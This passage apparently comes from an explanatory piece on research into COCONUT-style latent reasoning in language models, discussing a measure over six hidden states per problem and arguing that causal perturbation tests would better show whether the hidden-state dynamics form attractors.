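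Six states per problem can still show how training methods differ, because the researchers can compare the same step across thousands of problems. The measure rose sharply in COCONUT but not in a version whose training tied each hidden state to a written reasoning step. Duraipandian and colleagues interpret the rise as the model exploring several lines of reasoning, but acknowledge that linking the measure to reasoning would need causal tests.

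An attractor is defined by where a system ends up, and six states are too few to show that. The rule is also less constant than in a looped transformer, because each new hidden state becomes part of the context for the next. A stronger test would slightly change one hidden state, let the model continue, and measure whether the changed and unchanged paths come together. It would also show whether the change affects the answer. The researchers did compare two paths by rerunning the models with noise added to the prompt, but that noise stays in the context and can affect every later step.
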